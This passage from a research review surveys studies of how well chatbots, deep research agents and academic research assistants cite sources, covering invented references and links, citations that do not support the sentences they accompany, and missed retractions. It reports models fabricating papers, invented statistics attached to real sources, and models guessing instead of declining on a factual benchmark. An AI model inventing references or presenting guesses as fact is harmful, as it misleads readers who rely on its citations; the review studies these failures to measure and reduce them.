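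Naser also suggests a way to filter the results without opening a database. References that a model gave in at least two of three attempts matched a real record 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for references that appeared only once. Papers the model has memorised well recur across runs more often than fabrications do. The filter will favour famous papers, so someone looking for obscure ones would lose many of them along with the fabrications.

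Naser left out the largest models, but large, recent models can also fabricate references, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the 2026 tests by Topaz and colleagues.

### ChatGPT-5 on orthopaedic guidelines

Many people use a chatbot that can search but does not always do so. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* describes a test of one such chatbot in February and March 2026. Five medical students turned 70 recommendations from four American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons guidelines into questions. Each student asked ChatGPT-5 all 70 questions from a separate paid account and checked the references against PubMed.

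The 350 answers contained 2,736 references, and the students counted 195 of them (7.1%) as fabricated. Most answers had none, while the worst had seven. The count includes any work that PubMed does not index, so some of the 195 may be real books, reports or articles from smaller journals.

ChatGPT could choose to search the web, but the team did not record which answers used a search. The 7.1% therefore mixes answers from memory with answers from search in unknown proportions.

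The errors were clustered in some of the answers, which suggests that the answers were of different kinds. Just under half of the references were right in every detail. If errors fell at random, an answer with eight references, the typical number, would be entirely right less than 1% of the time, but 28 of the 350 answers (8%) were entirely right. Such clustering would occur if ChatGPT searched for only some questions, but differences between topics could have the same effect. For example, every answer on hip dysplasia in children had at least one error.

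The most common mistakes were in the PubMed number (37% of references), the title (31%) and the page numbers (27%). The year was wrong in 7%. Some titles blended two similar papers, and some PubMed numbers were off by only a digit or two. The scoring was strict because a small slip in a title counted as much as an entirely wrong title, and only one student checked each answer. Even so, a doctor who copied the references from one of these answers would have had a more than 90% chance of copying at least one mistake.

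### Real papers with wrong details

Rao and Callison-Burch's test shows how far search corrects such mistakes. Their three models had search turned on and were given the name of a real paper, so the results measure how well the models reported a paper's details, not whether they invented papers.

The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only about half of the entries were entirely correct. Much of the shortfall was harmless, since 10.1% of the details were just missing, most often an issue number or a DOI. Another 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% had no identifiable source, and 1.0% belonged to a different paper. The main score for authors, which checked only the first author's surname, was 91.1%. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname to match, accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points, often because the model had left out co-authors.

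The gap between much-cited and recent papers varied by model. The table shows the share of details each model got right in March 2026 or soon after.

| Papers | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cited, 2010–2022 | 91.7% | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| Little cited, 2015–2025 | 81.4% | 77.8% | 86.8% |
| New, 2025–2026 | 56.9% | 54.7% | 83.4% |

Search did not fully make up for what GPT-5 and Claude had not learned, since their results differ across the three rows. Gemini's drop is much smaller, so the weakness is not inherent in searching. More searching did not solve the problem either, as GPT-5 typically consulted 50 sources for each entry and Gemini eight. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute Gemini's results to closer use of what its search returned.

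Errors also came in two forms. Sometimes the model retrieved the wrong record, so the authors, title and journal were all wrong. In other cases, a single item was wrong in an otherwise good entry. Retrieving the wrong record is the more serious problem because it may lead the reader to a different paper.

Rao and Callison-Burch then tested a program, clibib, that looks up a paper's identifier through a service belonging to Zotero, a reference manager, and returns the stored record. When the models revised their first entries against these records, the share of entries with no errors rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Some of this gain may come from the scoring, because the researchers had also used clibib to build much of the answer key, though they had checked part of that key against PubMed and DBLP.

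The order of the steps also mattered. When a model searched and used clibib in a single pass, 4.8% of the details that had been right became wrong, compared with 0.8% when it wrote the entry first and corrected it afterwards.

### Links that lead nowhere

The largest test of chatbots with search checked whether their links work. Rao and colleagues took a set of answers, collected by other researchers, to 100 research questions in Chinese and English, and used software to try every web address in them. They counted an address as dead if it returned an error or did not respond. They made an exception for sites that refused the software access, because many academic publishers block automated visitors.

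The software then looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine. The last column of the table counts the links with no archived copy from any date.

| System | Links | Dead | Apparently invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
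| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than chatbots that search once (10.7% against 4.8%). The comparison includes only two agents, and almost three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's. OpenAI's agent invented links less often than six of the eight chatbots. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's agent can cite only addresses it has visited, while Google's may combine patterns from several addresses into a new one, but they could not inspect either product to check.

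The four OpenAI chatbots produced no out-of-date links. The archive had never saved any of the dead links they gave. A search engine's index always contains some pages that have since disappeared, so a chatbot that copied its links from search results should give a few out-of-date links. Their absence suggests that the chatbots generated the dead links themselves. The evidence is weak because each chatbot produced only about 18 to 35 dead links.

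Because the archive is incomplete, the last column includes some real pages, probably most often new ones and those on small websites. Rao and colleagues still describe their rates as lower bounds, partly because they did not count the addresses that blocked their software. But when they reopened a sample of unclear addresses in a real browser, 99.7% of those that had refused access were live, so the blocked addresses can include few invented links. Some websites also show an ordinary page for an address that never existed, and the software would accept it. The true rate could therefore be above or below the reported one.

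A model can also name a real paper but invent its link, just as it can attach the wrong PubMed number to a correct title. This may explain much of the apparent conflict with the cardiology test, where ChatGPT-5 invented nothing in its short lists, and with the 2026 test by Romanov and colleagues, where five of seven deep research agents invented no references. Both teams looked for the papers themselves, and the models they tested were newer than the ones in the table.

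Rao and colleagues put 2,177 questions from experts to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The share of links that were dead varied by academic field, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Medicine was near the top at 10.8%, mainly because of Claude, whose rate was 17.4% in medicine and 4.0% in mathematics. Gemini's rate in medicine was 5.3%.

These field rates count all dead links together, so they don't show how often links are invented. They also come from the lists of sources that the search tools returned, not from the text of the answers. High rates in medicine may mostly reflect how often health organisations move or delete their pages. Such links cause the same problem as invented ones for someone trying to check a claim, but fixing them requires a more up-to-date search index rather than a better model.

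### Giving the model a way to check

Rao and colleagues also wrote urlhealth, a program that checks whether a link works. If the site returns a "not found" error, the program looks for a copy in the Wayback Machine. It then labels the link as live, dead, likely invented or unknown. The "unknown" label covers blocked pages and failed connections.

They let three models call urlhealth while answering 435 of the experts' questions, so the models could replace bad links before finishing. The share of links that did not work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

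The fall to under 1% needs some qualification. In the breakdown of final answers, 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links are still labeled "likely invented," so the 0.6% cannot include all of them. The status of 10% to 20% of each model's links remained unknown, although most pages of this kind were live in the browser check. The model must also be able to use urlhealth's results. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, called urlhealth but kept proposing links that the program had already rejected, for up to 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of its final links did not work.

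The program also checks only that a page exists at the address, not that it is the page the answer describes, so a model could in principle replace an invented link with any working one, even if it is irrelevant.

Even so, the improvement matters for the dispute over search. The links improved because ordinary software checked what the models had written, with no change to the models and no scholarly collection. Bibliographic details improved in the same way with clibib. A chatbot's maker can therefore give it the protection that research assistants have by design, either by adding a check or by limiting its links to pages it has opened. However, a user usually cannot tell whether the maker has done so.

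### How often current models guess

The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than all of these tests. The closest evidence on them comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics that Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. It penalizes models for wrong answers but not for admitting that they don't know. At launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

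The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of those it failed to answer correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its hallucination rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%, even though only 20% of its responses were wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on the benchmark, but had a hallucination rate of 59% at its highest effort setting. A model can therefore answer more questions correctly than nearly all its rivals and still guess on most of the questions it cannot answer. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) reported hallucination rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

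The trend over time is less clear. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new version of the benchmark with some questions removed, added or revised, so the difference between 51% and the later 59% may come from the questions rather than the models.

AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge, so these rates don't measure how often a model invents papers. They do measure one cause of invention, a model's tendency to answer when it doesn't know the answer. One might reasonably expect Gemini 4 Argon to invent fewer references from memory than GPT-6.2 Astra. But a request for ten papers puts more pressure on a model to answer than a single question does, and a model that declines the question may still invent papers to complete the list.

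### What would settle the point

Some agents with search still invent references in 2026, but others searched the open web and invented none. Search therefore does not prevent invented references in every product, and a fixed scholarly collection is not the only way to prevent them. It is still unclear whether the best chatbots with search are now as unlikely to invent references as a research assistant.

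A direct test would give the same requests to one current model without search, with open-web search, and with a connection to a scholarly database, and also to a citation-linked research assistant. The orthopaedic team recommends a comparison of this kind with browsing on and off. The testers would have to record whether each answer actually involved a search, which that team could not do.

The requests would need to include obscure topics, new papers and lists long enough to use up the search results, since every tool does well on famous papers. People would then look up each reference in several databases, so that a real report missing from PubMed wasn't counted as invented. They would also need to report how often each tool declined to answer. Otherwise a tool that gives two safe references would look better than one that gives twenty with a single mistake.

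The list of sources that a search returned is a better check on links than the Wayback Machine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all provide these lists to developers, and Rao and colleagues used them to compare academic fields. Testers could compare each link in the written answer with the list and with any pages the model opened afterwards. A link found in neither would have come from the model, whether or not the archive holds a copy. A real page that nobody had archived would no longer look like an invention.

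If current chatbots never invented references, even when their searches found little, research assistants would lose their oldest advantage, and the case for using them would depend on how well their citations support the text. If chatbots still invented references only when a search found almost nothing, the solution would be for the tool to return a short list with a note that it is short.

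## Does the cited work support the claim?

A sentence can link to the right paper but misstate what the paper found. Research assistants and chatbots with search can both make this error, because in both a language model writes the sentences and chooses the source for each. The error takes longer to catch than an invented reference, because looking up a title takes seconds, while checking a claim means finding and reading the relevant passage.

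### Early AI search engines

Liu and colleagues ran the first large test of this problem and introduced the measures citation precision and citation recall. In February and March 2023, they collected answers to 1,450 queries from four AI search engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The queries included old Google searches, new Reddit questions, and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four people compared the answers with the cited pages. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision).

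One answer credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first direct image of a planet orbiting another star. The link led to a NASA page announcing that Webb had confirmed *its* first planet orbiting another star. Someone who glanced at the page would see the right telescope and subject, and would probably miss the difference.

The answers that people rated most helpful tended to have the least accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because some engines copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited. Copied text nearly always matches its source, but it often fails to answer the question. The 2023 percentages are out of date, but the problem remains, because a useful answer combines and rewords its sources, and each rewording can introduce an error.

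### Fourteen models writing cited reports

The most direct recent evidence comes from *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the accounting firm PwC. The team ran a deep research agent with 14 different models on questions from two public benchmarks. Software split each report into sentences, paired each sentence with its citations, fetched the cited pages and checked whether the links worked. A language model then judged whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates.

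For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked. The other two scores are below.

| Model | Cited page on topic | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.3% | 51.8% |
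| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The three open models did worse. They produced a cited report in only 17% to 40% of attempts, and the judge found support for 24% to 51% of their claims.

Newer models did not reliably score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the Claude models, outscored every model except Opus 4.5. Onweller and colleagues suggest that citing more sources makes models support their claims less well, because they have to keep more passages distinct while writing. OpenAI's models generated the most citations, and none of those models reached 60%.

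The team then tested this idea by limiting how many tool calls (searches and similar actions) the agent could make per report. The table shows the share of claims supported.

| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

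Over the same range, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic. So as the models searched more, they kept finding suitable pages but reported their contents less accurately. This is a problem for the case for chatbots, which rests partly on repeated searching, because more searches may find more of the relevant papers but give the reader a less accurate account of each.

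### What counted as a failure

The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, if the page did not mention it, or if the judge was uncertain. Some of the failed claims must be true statements with the wrong source attached, so GPT-5.4's score of 47.7% does not mean that more than half of its claims were false.

Another scoring rule also lowered the figures. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it. Suppose a paragraph has three sentences of background and a fourth that reports a trial result, with one citation at the end. The trial has to support all four sentences, and the background may well fail. Onweller and colleagues chose this rule because models often use one reference for several related claims. But it penalises models that write long stretches between citations, and a report built from 150 searches probably contains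 more linking and summarising sentences than one built from two. This could explain part of the fall in support.

The software also scored each pair of sentence and citation separately. If two pages each supported half of a sentence, both citations could fail, whereas Liu and colleagues would have counted both as accurate. When testing whether a page was on topic, the judge received only 5,000 characters of it, or about 800 words. If the test of support had the same limit, a figure from the results section of a long paper would count as absent. The models benefited from a rule that let a claim pass if it was merely consistent with the page.

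The judge's accuracy is also uncertain. The team calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but did not report how often its decisions matched people's.

The samples also look small. The paper reports 130 questions, but the share of attempts in which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth (83.3%, 93.3%, 96.7%), which fits 30 attempts per model and not 130. The paper gives no sample size for the test of search depth. The percentages for Claude Opus 4.6 at 10, 50 and 70 calls match totals of 39, 49 and 47 citations, although multiples of those numbers would also fit. If the smaller counts are right, each point may come from one report or very few. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the steady decline across seven settings, but one bad report could easily explain the drop from 37.2% to 16.7% at the end of GPT-5.4's column.

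Finally, the team used its own agent. ChatGPT and Claude run these models with their own searching and checking steps, so the scores apply more to the models than to the products. The most dependable result is that every model scored much lower on support than on topic, since the same judge scored the same pages on both.

### Where the errors enter

A deep research system often divides its work among several agents, each a language model with its own task. A searcher finds and condenses pages, a researcher writes notes from that material, and an orchestrator combines the notes into the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues liken this to a game of telephone. They report on Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the top three open-source systems on a public leaderboard in May 2026.

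Their method compares each sentence an agent writes with the material that agent received, rather than with the original web pages. A judge model first looks for passages in that material that support the sentence. If it finds no support, or support for only part of the sentence, the sentence is a hallucination. Otherwise, the judge checks whether the supporting passages had citations, whether the agent's sentence has any, and whether it includes all the citations it needs. A sentence can therefore be faithful to the material and still fail because its citations are missing or incomplete.

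To test the judge, two people labelled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. The judge's label matched the human label 76% of the time. This is decent agreement for a choice among six labels, though it leaves room for error in any single figure.

The team sampled up to ten sentences from each agent on each of 20 questions. The table shows the share with a mistake.

| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
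|---|---|---|---|
| Passage copied from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Summary of one page | none made | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of several pages | 62.0% | none made | none made |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft of the report | none made | 61.6% | none made |
| Final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The models handled single documents fairly well but often made mistakes when combining several. Model strength also mattered. AI-Q's orchestrator ran on GPT-5.2 and its researchers on a much smaller model, while TrajectoryKit used one small model throughout and did worst at the final step. Hirsch and colleagues did not run the same model in every role, so they cannot separate the effect of task difficulty from that of model ability.

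They then traced the errors in the finished reports back to the agents that made them. Citations supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed them in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. They traced 84.7% of AI-Q's errors to the orchestrator, the agent that assembled the report. That may overstate the orchestrator's share, because the tracing stops at the last agent to make a mistake. If the researcher and the orchestrator both mishandled a sentence, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator.

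About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were hallucinations, and the rest were failures to keep track of sources. In one of these, a researcher's note quoted and linked to Warren Buffett's 1992 letter to shareholders, but the orchestrator paraphrased the quotation and dropped the link. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited a note by its internal number, which means nothing to a reader. Nearly all of TrajectoryKit's errors were hallucinations, typically an invented statistic that the orchestrator had attached to a real source.

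An invented finding in a literature summary can end up in the reader's own paper, whereas a missing citation only wastes the reader's time.

### One claim from search to report

Hirsch and colleagues followed one false claim through every step of AI-Q as the system gathered material on how the US Space Force monitors the region between the Earth and the Moon. Its search tool found several articles and returned a short summary of them. According to the summary, the Space Force had created an office to coordinate this work and ensure that tracking data reached NASA, allied countries and civilian users. The summary also described an engine test for Oracle-M, a system for tracking objects in that region, as confirming that the data would go into joint databases. The office was real, but none of the articles contained the commitments about sharing data.

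Working from the summary, the researcher wrote in its notes that the office would integrate the data into joint databases and distribute it. The researcher attached the addresses of two articles that the search tool had supplied. This met the method's standards, because the sentence matched the summary and had the right citations.

The orchestrator then wrote that public reporting indicated "plans to integrate tracking data" into shared databases, and linked to three real articles about the office and the engine test. This sentence also matched its source notes.

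The links lead to genuine articles about the right office and the right test, but the articles don't mention the plan. Someone had to read them to find the error, because comparing the report with the researcher's notes would not have exposed it.

In another case, the error was harder to notice in the final report than in the notes. A researcher invented a procedure for scheduling capacity in Google's cloud service, including commands that do not exist, and cited Google's real documentation. The orchestrator reduced this to a general remark that such scheduling was available, leaving out the false commands, which an engineer would have spotted at once. The same could happen when a system condenses a wrong effect size into "studies report a benefit."

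### Showing the model the original text

Because copied passages were the most reliable material in AI-Q, Hirsch and colleagues tried giving the orchestrator those passages instead of the researchers' notes. In a separate test, they added one sentence to its instructions telling it not to use information without a citation. They ran each version on 50 questions.

| AI-Q version | Citation recall | Citation precision |
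|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Copied passages replace notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |

The quality of the reports barely changed. The gains in recall are only slightly larger than the standard errors of three to four points, so they are promising but not conclusive.

This result supports the way some research assistants work. Scholar QA copies exact quotes before it writes anything, and PaperQA2 summarises one passage at a time. A model still combines sources in both designs, and even the improved AI-Q gave no support for about 30% of the sentences that needed it.

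The table also shows how much the scoring matters. AI-Q's orchestrator used GPT-5.2, and 87.6% of its citations passed, while GPT-5.2 scored 58.8% in the PwC test. The systems and questions also differ, but a 29-point gap for the same model is a good reason not to quote either figure as GPT-5.2's general citation accuracy.

How much of each source a model sees also matters. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026), a small model running on a laptop wrote cited briefs on 63 topics taken from machine learning papers. The sources it retrieved supported 45% of its cited claims when it saw 400 characters of each source, and 58% when it saw 1,500. When Chaganti instead gave the model the sources cited in the original papers, support rose from 37% to 58% over the same range. At 1,500 characters, the model was equally faithful to its sources whether it retrieved them itself or was given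 the original ones, so accurate citations don't show that a tool found the best literature.

A small scoring model judged these claims, and a second one confirmed the gain from longer extracts. But Chaganti cites earlier research that found whole pages led to worse citations than short extracts. Since 1,500 characters is roughly the length of an abstract, the experiment doesn't show how much full text would add. This matters for research assistants, which often have only the abstract of a paywalled paper. Together with the PwC result, the experiment suggests that reading more of each source may help while adding more sources may hurt, though no one has tested both in the same system.

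### Legal research products

Lawyers have a stronger incentive than most people to check a source, and legal publishers sell them AI tools by promising reliable citations. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations." A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in its Westlaw product "to nearly zero." These products resemble research assistants that search the publisher's own collection.

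In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these tools between March and May 2024 with 202 preregistered questions. Some came from bar exam preparation, some concerned areas where courts disagree or the law had changed, and some contained a false premise. People with legal expertise scored every answer by hand. Another scorer, who had seen only the written scoring rules, agreed with them on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

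An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in about 17% of answers, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so in 33%. GPT-4 hallucinated in 43%, according to the chart reproduced in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). But GPT-4 was answering from memory, so the comparison is weak evidence about chatbots with search.

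Westlaw's answers were also the longest, at 350 words on average compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. One mistake fails the whole answer, so a longer answer has more chances to fail. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated less often partly because it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

Other fields can learn more from the individual mistakes than from the error rates. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It cited a real case that a different judge had decided. LexisNexis could defend calling this citation "hallucination-free" only in the narrow sense that the link worked.

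Westlaw's tool wrote that the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States* that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has received back part of the loan money. The Court held the opposite. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the state supreme court decision that struck it down. A search for text about the law would find that decision because it describes the law.

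Scientific papers also describe theories they go on to reject and earlier findings they fail to reproduce, so a passage can match the question closely and still be something the paper argues against. HKUST Library found a milder version of this problem when a research assistant drew its conclusion from the introductory remarks in an abstract.

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the legal study with caution because it appears to have tested older versions of the products. That caution is fair for the error rates, which are more than two years old. But the mistakes have a more lasting cause, since retrieval by similarity finds text, and the text of an opinion is not the same thing as the court's decision.

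A test called SourceCheckup checked whether the sources that models cited supported the statements in their answers to medical questions. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, the test showed that working links did not ensure fully supported answers, even when the models retrieved their sources. The article adds that readers need to know which source is cited for which claim, which a list of links at the end of an answer does not show.

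### Elicit, Consensus and Scite

None of these tests included the research assistants that students and scientists use most. A search for independent tests of whether Elicit, Consensus and Scite cite work that supports their claims found only anonymous pages and pages from companies that sell AI services. Such tests may still exist.

AstaBench comes closest to testing whether the works Elicit cites support its claims, but its score for cited answers combines claim support with relevance and coverage. It also did not check whether the quotes supplied by the tools were genuine. HKUST Library's trial compared statements with their sources, but for only one question.

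There is reason to expect the three to differ. In HKUST Library's trial, Consensus cited the fewest open-access papers, and the library thought that citing more of them could make a tool's summaries more accurate. If so, a tool's citations may support its claims better in fields where most papers are free to read than in fields where most are behind paywalls.

Developers of other assistants have run their own tests, such as the expert check of PaperQA2's statements and the test that gave OpenScholar a citation F1 of 48. *SciTrue* (Tan, 2026) presents a tool that links each part of a claim to a source. People checked 300 of these links and found them more accurate than those from GPT-4o with search and Perplexity. The tool's own developers reported this result, and both of the products they compared it with are older.

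### A comparison that would settle it

ChatGPT and Elicit differ in both their models and how they handle papers, so a useful test would hold the model constant. The comparison that would settle the question of invented references would largely work here too, if the research assistant ran on the same model as the chatbot, as Scholar QA can. The test would also put the same questions to Elicit, Consensus and Scite as they are sold. If the model supported its claims better inside the assistant, the assistant's design would explain the improvement. If it did equally well in both, users would do better to choose the strongest model and worry less about the product.

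People who know the field would have to read the cited papers in full, without knowing which tool had produced each claim. They would need library access so that they did not mistake a paywalled paper for one that does not address the claim. For each claim, they would record whether the paper supported it, supported part of it, did not address it or contradicted it. The PwC figures are hard to interpret because they combine the last two categories. The readers would also note whether a claim with the wrong source was still true, and count sentences without a citation separately.

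The test should include at least two search depths, because the PwC result suggests that a chatbot's quick answer and its deep research report may differ more than two rival products do. It should also include papers that report a view and then reject it, the scientific equivalent of the Missouri case.

Checking the tools' claims by hand would take a lot of work, but it is feasible. With 200 claims from a tool, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, or somewhat more because claims from the same answer tend to be supported or unsupported together. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators took about ten minutes per sentence. At that speed, one person could check 200 claims from each of six tools in 200 hours, and a second reader would double the hours. A judge model could then score later versions of the tools, if someone first measured how often it agreed with the human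 readers on these claims.

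## Is the cited work sound?

An answer can cite a real paper, report its result correctly and still rest on bad evidence. For example, a cited trial of teach-back may have had too few patients to support a conclusion. Or the journal may have retracted the paper, withdrawing it because of errors or misconduct discovered after publication. Researchers who test how AI tools handle unsound work have mostly used retracted papers, because retractions are usually documented.

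### Fifteen retracted papers, nine tools

In May 2026, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues published *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. Between June and September 2025, they had tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers: the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. Thirteen were medical, including Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper in the *Lancet*, the source of the false claim that a vaccine causes autism.

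The team asked each tool five questions about every paper. They asked for an overview of publications on the paper's keywords, then for relevant articles on the same keywords, then for a summary of the paper. Finally, they asked whether the paper was retracted, and why. They counted an answer as wrong if it used the paper without mentioning the retraction or only called the paper "controversial". They asked every question twice to see whether the answers changed.

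| Tool, June–September 2025 | All five answers right | Retracted paper in overviews, no warning | Verdict changed on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 6.7% |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 16.0% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2.7% |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 16.0% |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 22.7% |
| Copilot | 4 | 2 | 10.7% |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 25.3% |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 10.7% |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 9.3% |

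None of the bottom three research tools got all five answers right for any paper. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools rely on stored databases that no longer match PubMed and Crossmark, a service that shows whether a publisher has updated a paper.

The gap is narrower in the overviews, which are closer to what most people ask for. The research tools used a retracted paper without a warning in 20 of 45 cases (44%), compared with 23 of 90 (26%) for the general tools, and Claude and Perplexity did no better than Consensus and ScienceOS. The zeros must therefore be largely due to the questions that named the paper. A tool built to answer research questions from stored papers may have no way to look up whether a paper has been retracted.

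The choice of papers probably also helped the chatbots. Scientists and journalists have written a great deal about the most cited retracted papers, so those retractions could be in a chatbot's training data or easy to find on the web. A tool could also pass the overview questions just by failing to find the paper. OpenEvidence, which the team analysed separately because it covers only health care, did well on overviews but poorly at identifying retracted papers.

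### Ninety-three papers on stem cells

In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) used less famous papers. They collected 93 retracted stem cell papers from PubMed and turned each one's conclusion into a question, such as which study concludes that certain particles from bone marrow stem cells may help treat a brain tumour. The correct answer was the retracted paper, so they tested whether the chatbot also mentioned the retraction.

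| Chatbot | Used a retracted paper | Noted the retraction | Fabricated a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 74 of 93 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

ChatGPT noted the retraction in about 62% of the answers that used a retracted paper, and Grok in 46%. (The paper's text also gives Grok's count in the first column as 53, but that cannot be right, because Grok and ChatGPT had 59 of these papers in common.) DeepSeek cited the fewest retracted papers of the three, but that doesn't make it the safest, because it hardly ever found the right paper and made one up instead. It also made up a paper in place of each of the 20 sound papers that the team added as a check. None of the chatbots wrongly described a sound paper as retracted.

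### Why a tool misses a retraction

A model answering from memory has no record of retractions made after its training data ends, and it often misses older ones too. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without web access on the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention online. The journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Depending on the model, 82% to 88% of the answers still described the paper as not retracted. A common reason was that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction, which suggests that the models checked the supplied text for a notice instead of drawing on their training data.

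The models in Thelwall's test rarely called a sound paper retracted. Chatbots made this mistake much more often in a 2025 study by Konradin Metze and colleagues, according to *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* on Retraction Watch, a website that reports on retractions and keeps a database of them. Metze's team gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers, most of them by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with an exceptional number of retractions. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly labelled almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the papers by other people called J. Boldt. Boldt's reputation may have influenced the chatbots, whereas Thelwall's models did not see authors' names.

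A tool that looks papers up can still miss a retraction if its records don't include the notice. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay compared how several tools handled two retracted papers from 2020. Elicit, Scholar QA and the deep research agents from OpenAI and Google all pointed out the retraction of the first paper, which critics had discussed widely. The second paper's retraction, in 2021, attracted one Retraction Watch post and a brief online comment, and Scholar QA summarised that paper without a warning. Tay thinks Scholar QA had relied on criticism in later papers to flag the first. Undermind missed the first retraction but caught the second, because only its record of the second paper had "RETRACTED" in the title. The deep research agents caught both, since they could find the Retraction Watch post on the open web.

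A tool can also fail to mention a retraction that is in its own records. Scite's ordinary search page marked the famous paper as retracted, but Scite Assistant summarised it without a warning. Tay also found that ChatGPT with the o3 model, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several research assistants summarised an uploaded PDF without mentioning its retraction, even though "RETRACTED" was printed across the page. Tay recommends that tools look up an uploaded paper's DOI in a list of retractions before summarising it.

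### Abstracts, full text and the open web

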